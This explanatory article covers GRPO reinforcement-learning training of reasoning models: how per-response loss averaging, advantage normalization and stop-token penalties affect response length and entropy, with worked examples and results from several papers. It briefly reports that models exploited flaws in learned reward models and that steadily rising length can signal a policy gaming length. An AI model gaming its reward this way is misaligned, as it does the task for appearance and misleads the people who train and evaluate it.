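# Growing response length and rising entropy in GRPO training of reasoning models as signs of degradation

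## How GRPO trains a reasoning model, and what length and entropy measure

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training software raises the probability of the responses that score well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for this. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it the following year to train its R1 models.

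Engineers who run GRPO training track the average length of the model's answers and its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. In some runs, both rise while accuracy stalls or falls. Longer answers alone do not indicate degradation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that made GRPO famous, gave longer and longer answers throughout training while its scores in competition mathematics rose.

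### Sampling, checking and updating

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A response is one sampled answer, including its chain of thought. It ends when the policy produces a special stop token or when the software cuts it off at a maximum length.

The reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can check it automatically. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and returns 1 if it matches the known result and 0 if it does not. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both checks, along with an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen models exploit their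 flaws during large-scale training. The automatic check covers only the final answer, so correct responses of 300 and 30,000 tokens both receive 1, and a sound argument that ends in an arithmetic slip receives 0.

In each round of training, the policy samples a group of N responses to each prompt in a batch, and the checker scores them. The software calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. The adjusted policy samples the next batch. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses, per update. To save time, it generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 batches of 512. The earlier DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question with a limit of 1,024 tokens each,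 while R1-Zero started with a limit of 32,768.

Before GRPO, the standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how well a response is going at each token. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's reward with the group average, which saves a good deal of memory. It is less precise, however, because every token in a response gets the same advantage. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) notes that the method therefore treats all tokens as equally responsible for the result. If a response goes wrong in its last line, the update also makes the correct lines before it less likely.

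### The objective

The quantity that GRPO tries to maximize, averaged over prompts, is in its original form

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] − β Dᵢₜ }

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, oᵢ for the i-th of the N responses, |oᵢ| for its length in tokens, t for a position in it, and Aᵢ for its advantage.

The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current policy's probability for the token at position t, divided by the old policy's probability for the same token. The old policy is the copy of the weights that sampled the response. Right after sampling, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1. Raising the probability of a token in a good response raises ρᵢₜ, which raises the objective. In a bad response Aᵢ is negative, so the objective rises when ρᵢₜ falls.

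Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With the common setting ε = 0.2, if a token in a correct response had probability 0.10, raising it increases the objective only until it reaches 0.12. In a wrong response, lowering it increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping doesn't block corrections. If earlier updates have lowered the token's probability in the correct response to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, and the update that raises it again keeps its full strength. In *Lecture 4* of his course on post-training, Lambert points out that clipping never acts if the software makes a single update per batch, since all ratios are then 1. It matters when the software splits the batch into portions or goes over it several times, because the weights have changed before the later updates.

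ε is usually 0.2, but DeepSeek reports using 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. Read literally, that removes the lower limit, since 1 − 10 is negative and a ratio of probabilities cannot be, and lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before reaching the upper limit. DeepSeek chose this value because a low one removed the gradient from many tokens and hurt performance, though it also warned that a high one may make training unstable.

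The factor 1/|oᵢ| averages the loss within each response, so every response carries the same total weight regardless of length. At equal advantage, a token in a 10,000-token response therefore gets a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours long wrong answers. Some runs called GRPO lack the factor. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for the widely used training library TRL, the library leaves it out and divides by the total number of tokens instead. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has one ratio for each whole response and no division by length, so we can't tell from it how the software behind R1-Zero averaged its loss.

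The last term is an optional penalty for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model, usually the model from before this training. Dᵢₜ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference copy's. If q is the reference copy's probability for the sampled token divided by the current policy's, the estimate is q − ln q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The weight β was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, and for R1-Zero DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many later runs drop the penalty, and TRL omits it by default. Liu and colleagues' rationale is that the penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, whereas the accuracy of a rule-based check doesn't depend on the policy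 staying in such a region.

PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so the deductions add up over a response. DeepSeek suggests that this may have discouraged long responses. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so it does not accumulate in the reward.

### The advantage, worked out

With rewards of 1 and 0 the advantage has a closed form. GRPO takes a response's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If k of the N responses are correct, the mean is k/N and the standard deviation is √(k(N − k))/N. A correct response therefore has advantage (1 − k/N) divided by √(k(N − k))/N, and a wrong one has −k/N divided by the same number. These simplify to

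A = +√((N − k)/k) for a correct response

A = −√(k/(N − k)) for a wrong response

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a short proof. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58, apart from rounding.

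| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

Many programs use N − 1 instead of N when they compute the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in the example to +1.62 and −0.54. *SPPO* (2026) starts from this version of the formula.

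When all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, the definition gives zero divided by zero, which Lambert's code avoids by adding 0.0001 to the standard deviation.) The policy learns nothing about correctness from such a prompt, which affects it only through the KL penalty, or not at all if β = 0. TRL logs the share of samples that fall in such groups, and a rising share means that more of the run's compute goes to generating responses the policy can't learn from.

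Between the extremes, the strength of the signal depends on how many responses are correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for 0/1 rewards, a GRPO step on a prompt equals the standard deviation in the table's last column times the contrast between the correct and incorrect responses. The step is therefore largest when half the responses are correct. Without the division by the standard deviation, the step would shrink even faster towards the ends of the table, which is why Liu and colleagues object that the division gives very easy and very hard questions too much weight.

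### Token entropy

At each position the policy has a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of that distribution is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.17 nats. If instead it gives four tokens 0.25 each, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Raising e to the power of H turns the figure into an effective number of choices, about 1.2 in the first case and exactly 4 in the second. The ceiling, with all tokens equally likely, is about 11.9 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000.

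Entropy describes the whole distribution before a token is drawn. In training logs, it is easy to confuse with surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability of the token drawn. In the confident example, the surprisal is 0.03 if the likely token is drawn and 4.61 if one of the others is. The entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

At each step, training software reports the average of H over the tokens of the sampled responses. Many papers call this average "policy entropy", but it differs from the entropy of complete responses, a distinction drawn in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026). The entropy of complete responses is −Σ π(y) ln π(y), where the sum runs over every possible response y and π(y) is its probability. By the chain rule for entropy, this equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, so it grows with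 length when the mean per token is fixed. If responses average 0.3 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is about 300 nats. If they double in length at the same average, the total doubles while the logged mean stays at 0.3. If the extra 1,000 tokens are near-certain repetition, the logged mean halves to about 0.15, although the responses are as varied as before.

The average also mixes correct and wrong responses. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six objectives, including GRPO, and wrong responses had higher token entropy at the end of all twelve runs. Wrong responses come disproportionately from hard questions, which alone could explain the gap, so the researchers repeated the comparison on questions with at least eight correct and eight wrong responses. The confidence interval still excluded equality in ten of the twelve runs, though they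 trained each model only once with each objective. If correct responses average 0.2 nats and wrong ones 0.4, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% lowers the logged entropy from 0.30 to 0.25 without any change in how uncertain either kind is, and a fall in accuracy raises it.

Entropy falls in most published runs. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes entropy collapse as the usual outcome, and *UloRL* (2025) shows a gradual decline in the baseline runs of three models. Entropy rises under particular conditions, such as when Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, or when *UloRL* excluded from the update those tokens in correct responses that the model already predicted with high confidence.

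### Length statistics

The basic length curve is the mean number of tokens per response in the sampled batch. Like the entropy curve, it pools right and wrong answers, which can differ greatly in length. Fatemi and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses to the MATH500 benchmark from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The correct ones averaged 3,518 tokens and the wrong ones 11,519. Wrong responses were longer on average for all four models and three benchmarks they tried, though the gap was sometimes small. On science and engineering questions, Phi-4 averaged 383 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong. Difficulty accounts for some of the gap, since hard problems lead to both longer responses and more errors. Because of this gap, the mean length depends on accuracy. About 83% of the 4,000 responses were correct, and the overall mean was about 4,890 tokens. If accuracy fell to 60%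 and both group means stayed the same, the overall mean would rise to about 6,700. Separate means for correct and wrong responses show whether the responses themselves have grown.

The maximum length also distorts the mean length. A response cut off at the limit is counted as that length, even if it would have run much longer, and it usually scores 0 because it has no final answer yet. Hugging Face's TRL library therefore logs the truncated share, which is the fraction of responses cut off by the limit, and a second mean over only the responses that ended with a stop token. This second mean can also mislead, since it may fall while responses grow if the longest ones no longer finish and so are excluded. TRL logs the truncated share as the "clipped ratio" of completions, which is unrelated to the clipping of probability ratios.

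The share of truncated responses is worth plotting separately from mean length. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov, an objective that limits the updates most responsible for lowering entropy, scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Between those steps, its responses reached the token limit, and the share with a boxed final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Mean length can't rise further once nearly all responses are at the limit, so a flat length curve at that point does not mean that training has stabilized.

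### How growing length came to look like growing ability

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the training curves of R1-Zero, which it made by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The mean response length on the training problems also rose, and DeepSeek labelled this growth "thinking time". Its report also highlighted an "aha moment", when the model suddenly used the word "wait" more often as it went back over its own steps.

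Response length and accuracy rose together, and many readers concluded that longer responses caused the higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues write that people frequently interpreted the lengthening as a sign of advanced abilities such as self-reflection, and several groups set out to reproduce it. The run cannot establish that link. Part of the increase in length came from a changed setting. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and accuracy jumped. The jump suggests that the extra room helped on some problems, which is evidence for healthy growth, but we can infer little from it about the thousands of steps before it.

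Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base before GRPO training on 500 mathematics questions and found that its responses already contained phrases such as "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero produced these phrases more often, but responses with them were not necessarily more accurate. Lambert's illustrative table of things to monitor lists a stable or slightly rising length as healthy and a monotonic increase, which would include R1-Zero's, as a sign that the policy is gaming length.

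Responses can grow longer during training without becoming more accurate. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes instruction-tuned models that got better at visual questions under reinforcement learning while their responses stayed short and trivial. The team regarded increasing length as the key characteristic of R1's success, so it added a reward for longer responses. The responses grew substantially, but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same. These were small models working with images, very different from R1-Zero, so the result leaves open whether R1-Zero needed its long responses.

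## Averaging the loss within each answer weakens the penalty on long wrong answers

One possible reason responses grow without becoming more accurate is that the GRPO objective divides each response's loss by its length, |oᵢ|, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong response.

In March 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed a version of GRPO without this bias, called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". In the same month Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, attributed a rise in both length and entropy to the same averaging. But in some setups tested later, this averaging makes responses shorter.

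### How the division changes the update

The aim of the training is to raise the expected reward. The standard way to do this is to move the weights, for each sampled response o with reward R, in the direction

(R − b) ∇ log π(o)

where π(o) is the probability of the whole response, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and b is a baseline such as the group's mean reward. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so log π(o) is a sum over tokens. Every token gets the same factor R − b, and the length appears nowhere.

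In GRPO, right after sampling, when all probability ratios are 1, a response contributes

(A/|o|) ∇ log π(o)

This is the update that the standard method would make if the response's advantage were A/|o| instead of A. For a correct response, an advantage of 1 becomes 1/500 if the response has 500 tokens and 1/4,000 if it has 4,000. For a wrong response, an advantage of −1 becomes −1/500 or −1/4,000, so the longer wrong response gets a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

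The division also interferes with the baseline. Normally, subtracting b makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. If E stands for the average over responses sampled from the policy, then

E[ b ∇ log π(o) ] = b ∇ Σ π(o) = b ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. Liu and colleagues give a token-by-token version of this argument in an appendix and conclude that neither the length nor the standard deviation belongs in the objective. With the division by length, the baseline term becomes

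E[ (b/|o|) ∇ log π(o) ] = b ∇ E[ 1/|o| ]

which is generally not zero. GRPO subtracts this term, so the update lowers the average of 1/|o|, and the way to do that is to write longer responses, right or wrong. The reward term pulls in the other direction, since it raises the average of R/|o| and so favours short correct responses. Which pull wins depends on how many responses are correct and how long each kind is.

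### A worked group

For example, a group of four responses might contain two correct ones, with 500 and 1,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, with 500 and 4,000. Because half of the group is correct, the advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one.

The table shows each token's weight in the update, in ten-thousandths, under three ways of averaging. Sample-level averaging divides a token's loss by the length of its response and then by four, the number of responses. Token-level averaging divides it by the 6,000 tokens in the group. Constant averaging divides it by four and by a fixed number, here a maximum length of 4,000 tokens.

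| Response | Sample-level | Token-level | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +5.00 | +1.67 | +0.63 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +2.50 | +1.67 | +0.63 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −5.00 | −1.67 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.63 | −1.67 | −0.63 |

Under sample-level averaging, a token in the short wrong response gets eight times the penalty of a token in the long one. The other two schemes penalize both equally. The four weights add up to +1.88 under sample-level averaging and to zero under the other two schemes. If all four responses open with the same word, that word cannot explain why two of them failed, but the positive sum means the sample-level update makes it more likely.

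We assume that the first token decides which of the four responses follows, and that each starts with a probability of 25%. To a first approximation, a sample-level update that lowers the short wrong response to 20% lowers the long wrong one only to 24%, and raises the correct ones to 29.1% and 26.9%. Accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, but the mean length of the wrong responses grows from 2,250 tokens to about 2,410. A constant-averaging update with the same gain in accuracy lowers both wrong responses to 22%, so their mean length stays at 2,250.

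In this example, the mean length over all responses falls from 1,500 tokens to about 1,474 with sample-level averaging and to 1,410 with constant averaging, because correct responses are shorter. The overall length curve can therefore hide the bias while accuracy is climbing quickly, and the mean length of wrong responses shows it better. Once accuracy levels off, nothing offsets the shift from short wrong responses to long ones.

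Within one group, token-level and constant averaging differ only in scale, but they weight groups differently. DAPO divides by the group's total token count, so a token in a group with 60,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of a token in a group with 6,000, and length still affects how much each prompt counts. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and change only the size of the gradient.

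*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that removing the bias adds noise. Sample-level averaging gives each of the four responses a quarter of the total weight, while either alternative gives the 4,000-token response two thirds, so a single long sample can dominate what the policy learns from the prompt.

### The objection that the sum grows too

Fatemi and colleagues argue that the relation between length and loss is less simple than Liu and colleagues suggest, because a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. They trace the growth in length to the stop token instead.

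They are right about the value of the loss. When all ratios are 1, a response contributes its advantage divided by the group size, whatever its length. In the worked group, that is +0.25 or −0.25. But the optimizer follows the gradient, where the extra terms do not generally make up for the divisor. Each term changes the probability of one token in one context. The long wrong response has 3,500 more terms than the short one. These lower the probabilities of later tokens but add nothing directly to the penalty on the first token, which is still one-eighth as large as in the short wrong response.

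The objection is stronger when a response repeats itself. If 4,000 tokens repeat one phrase, many of the terms point in nearly the same direction, and their sum can grow almost as fast as the divisor. Sample-level averaging then weakens the penalty on the phrase much less than the table suggests.

One of Fatemi and colleagues' own theorems includes the length bias. It compares the first-token gradients of two correct responses that have different lengths and diverge at that token. The condition for the shorter response to get the larger gradient contains the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, which comes from dividing by |o|. Because this ratio is below 1, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the shorter response generally gets the stronger reinforcement. When the advantage is negative, the same algebra gives the longer wrong response the weaker penalty, as Liu and colleagues claimed.

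### What happened when Liu and colleagues removed the division

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH training set, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. They used 0/1 rewards and no KL penalty, and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

At first, length and reward rose together in both runs, as in R1-Zero. Once the reward began improving more slowly, responses kept getting longer in the GRPO run but did not grow out of control in the Dr. GRPO run. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong responses were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy did not suffer. This fits the arithmetic, since the bias should show most clearly in wrong responses and after accuracy has stopped rising quickly.

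However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. This second change alters the weight of hard questions, whose responses tend to be longer, so it could also have affected length.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which was weak at mathematics until they trained it on more mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, a pattern they call "double-increase". Much of the growth in length disappeared under Dr. GRPO, so the rise under GRPO may not mean that Llama had learned to reason at length. In a related run, Dr. GRPO raised the average score on the five benchmarks from 0.1% to 20.7% for a version of this Llama model trained on questions joined to their solutions. A model can therefore improve a great deal without the bias, though this result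 doesn't show how long its responses needed to be.

The bias is older than GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they read (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the software packs text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, response lengths vary, so the same division introduces a bias.

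Responses also lengthened in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero that used PPO instead of GRPO. Their code also averaged the loss within each answer, so the averaging may have contributed to the growth there too. Fatemi and colleagues' analysis of PPO starts from the same kind of averaged loss, and their result that a longer wrong response has a smaller loss depends on that average.

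The bias can explain at most part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Liu and colleagues measured responses to 500 MATH questions before and after R1-Zero's training, excluding those cut off by the length limit. The average wrong response grew from 1,039 to 8,206 characters, and the average correct one from 621 to 4,965. Both became about eight times as long, although the bias on its own favours shorter correct responses. R1-Zero also solved harder questions than its base model did, and these need longer solutions, so the two groups of correct responses are not strictly comparable. Still, an eightfold increase among correct responses suggests a cause besides the weak penalty on wrong ones.

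### DAPO and the "unhealthy increase"

In *DAPO*, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to match DeepSeek's results with the base model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 with that model, but the team's first GRPO run reached only 30%. The training set held 17,000 competition problems, rewritten so that every answer was an integer. Each round sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, which produces the same advantages as 1 and 0 after GRPO's normalization.

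*DAPO* plots entropy and mean response length under sample-level and token-level loss, and reports that sample-level loss leads to "an unhealthy increase in entropy and response length". It also notes that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. Sample-level averaging gives each of those tokens a small penalty, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid them. For the same reason, it learns less from good reasoning in long correct responses. *DAPO* links the loss to entropy as well as length, whereas Liu and colleagues' account concerns only length. If gibberish persists because its penalty is weak, the policy keeps spreading probability over unsuitable tokens, and entropy can rise along with length.

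The rising entropy curve probably doesn't come from plain GRPO. In the same paper, entropy fell quickly in the initial GRPO runs and stopped collapsing only after the team raised the upper clipping limit. The ablation adds one change at a time, and token-level loss comes after that higher limit. The paper doesn't state which other changes were active in the runs behind the entropy and length plots. If those runs came from the same stage as the ablation, the higher limit was already holding entropy up, and the averaging determined whether it rose too far.

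The ablation gives these scores on AIME 2024:

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + no loss on truncated responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Token-level loss added one point, the smallest gain in the table. Each score averages 32 attempts at 30 questions, or 960 responses. Random sampling gives such a score a standard error of up to 1.6 points, before counting any differences between training runs, so a one-point gain is no evidence of better accuracy. *DAPO* acknowledges that the gain is small and says it keeps token-level loss for stability and healthier growth in length.

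The order of the steps also matters, because the two changes that deal with overlong responses came before token-level loss and may already have removed some of the harm it would otherwise have prevented. The steps also may not carry over to other setups. Dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, added eight points in the table. But Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on Countdown, a number puzzle, and got the best results without dynamic sampling.

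Responses still grew longer overall in the full DAPO run, which used token-level loss, though with periods of stagnation and decline, and accuracy reached 50%. Entropy also rose slowly, which the team considered good for performance. The team objected to sample-level loss because length and entropy rose too far and too fast under it.

### Setups where the same averaging shortens responses

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that removing sample-level averaging from GSPO, a relative of GRPO, made responses longer. Sample-level averaging therefore does not always lengthen responses.

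GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) computes one probability ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. With clipping, either all of the response's tokens contribute to the update or none do. GSPO still divides by response length. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) gives a token's weight under GSPO as the advantage times the response's ratio, divided by the group size and the response length. When the ratios are 1, this is the same weight as in GRPO.

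Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss function. The model's responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

They attribute the difference to which responses clipping removes. GSPO clips far more tokens than GRPO because it drops whole responses. In their setup the upper limit was also looser than the lower one (0.0025 against 0.002), so clipping removed more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominated the update, and among correct responses, sample-level averaging favours short ones. Under GRPO, they argue, correct and wrong responses roughly balance, and the length bias does not have a very significant effect. This is a much milder view of GRPO than the Dr. GRPO paper's. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because their experiments vary the loss function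 and the training data but not the clipping limits.

Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Responses became longer and more accurate:

| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Mean length (tokens) | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| | AIME 2024 (%) | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| | MATH500 (%) | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Mean length (tokens) | 6,757 | 11,014 |
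| | AIME 2024 (%) | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| | AIME 2025 (%) | 59.2 | 76.3 |

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO remove the same factor, but response length moves in opposite directions. In the LUSPO runs, length grew as accuracy clearly improved, so anyone who treated rising length as a warning would have stopped the better run.

The training data also affected response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a collection of science questions with charts and diagrams, its responses collapsed in length. Responses grew when they added DAPO's mathematics problems without changing the loss. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require.

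*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes another case of shortening. The task is to find objects in crowded images, and a response gets longer with every object the model reports. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have a positive advantage. The paper derives the same ratio as in the worked group, with a token's weight inversely proportional to the length of its response, and concludes that sample-level averaging pushed the policy towards reporting fewer objects. The developers therefore switched to a constant divisor.

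The choice of averaging sometimes makes little visible difference. Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and mean lengths stayed mostly between 600 and 1,000 tokens with all three. They used a batch size of only 32 and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so training may have changed the model too little for the bias to build up.

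### What token-level averaging does instead

Token-level loss weights every token equally, so longer responses get more total weight. In the worked group, the two wrong responses average 2,250 tokens and the two correct ones average 750, so the wrong responses get three times the total weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this sign-length coupling. When wrong responses are longer, as they usually are, token-level updates mostly push probabilities down.

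They count this as a bias, but Dr. GRPO's constant averaging has the same imbalance and, as derived above, follows the gradient of expected reward. A long response involves more token choices. The imbalance can still cause trouble in practice because each update relies on a few samples and the policy changes between updates.

Huang and colleagues proposed a compromise called balanced aggregation. It averages the loss over all tokens of the correct responses and separately over all tokens of the wrong ones, then weights the two averages by the number of responses of each kind. In the worked group, every correct token gets +3.33 ten-thousandths and every wrong token gets −1.11. Within each kind, tokens have the same weight regardless of the length of their response, and the two kinds have equal total weight.

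They compared the three schemes in otherwise identical 500-step runs, with two models and two sets of math problems. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks at its peak and at the last step.

| Model and training set | Sample-level (%) | Token-level (%) | Balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
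| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Token-level averaging reached a higher peak accuracy than sample-level averaging in three of the four settings but finished lower in three of the four. Huang and colleagues conclude that token-level averaging worked better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sample-level averaging worked better on Qwen3-1.7B. They argue that equal weight per response did more harm in the Qwen2.5 runs, where lengths varied more, and that the imbalance of token-level averaging did more harm in the Qwen3 runs, where the gap between correct and wrong responses was larger. The data fit this explanation only loosely, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished almost a point higher with sample-level averaging on DAPO-17k, and the differences in peak accuracy are mostly below one point.

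*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that token-level loss worked better on Qwen3-8B-Base, especially with hard training problems, while sample-level loss worked better in most settings on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. The paper suggests that a tuned model already reasons stably and gains little from weighting tokens equally.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book for practitioners about failed training runs on small budgets, blames token-level averaging for rambling. It recommends sample-level averaging when length creeps up while accuracy stays flat. Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team advise the opposite. According to the book, token-level averaging spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer thinly over its many tokens. The worked group shows that sample-level averaging does this. Under token-level averaging, the long wrong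 response gets the full penalty on each token and by far the largest total penalty. The chapter offers no measurements that contradict this.

The recommendation could still work in a run where most responses are correct. Sample-level averaging gives a token in the 500-token correct response twice the weight of one in the 1,000-token correct response, and token-level averaging removes that advantage for shorter responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues give the general rule that sample-level averaging shortens responses when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. A team that sees responses growing would therefore need to know how many are correct before choosing how to change the loss.

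## Wrong answers, hard problems and the stop token

Fatemi and colleagues instead attribute growing response length to how training penalizes the stop token. In a wrong response, the stop token gets the same negative advantage as every other token. The update makes the policy less likely to end its answer at that point, so next time it may continue. This effect does not depend on dividing the loss by length, so changing how the loss is averaged would not remove it.

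The effect exists, but correct responses in the same group counteract it. It is clearest in experiments that remove the correct responses.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns one response of T tokens that ends with a stop token and has advantage A. In the proof, Fatemi and colleagues hold the rest of the group fixed. They compare the old policy with a new one that gives the same probability to every token before the last, so that only the probability of stopping at position T can change. Let ρ be the new stopping probability divided by the old one. Leaving out the division by group size, the response's loss, which training tries to reduce, is

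L = −(A/T) (T − 1 + ρ)

If the advantage A is negative, lowering the probability ratio ρ reduces the loss until ρ reaches 1 − ε, where clipping prevents further reduction. If A is positive, raising ρ reduces the loss until ρ reaches 1 + ε. Training on a wrong response therefore makes the stop token less likely, and training on a correct one makes it more likely.

The proof also assumes that the old stopping probability was neither very small nor very large. The update changes the stop token's score, which the network converts into a probability p, in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A policy that is almost certain to stop after boxing its answer therefore hardly changes, even if the answer is wrong. The update matters where the policy might either stop or go on, for example to check its work.

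The proof applies to any last token, not only the stop token. If the last token were "therefore", the same algebra would show that a wrong response makes "therefore" less likely. The theorem also leaves out the other T − 1 tokens and the other responses in the group, both of which affect length.

### Correct responses push the stop token back up

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. If one response in eight is correct, its stop token gets an advantage of +2.65, and those of the seven wrong responses get −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. These cancel out if every token has equal weight and all eight responses end normally. Sample-level averaging divides each token's advantage by the length of its response, so when the wrong responses are longer, their stop tokens have less weight and the net effect favours stopping.

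The balance is only numerical, because the stop tokens follow different texts. The policy could learn to stop after sound solutions and continue after doubtful ones, which would make responses longer for a good reason.

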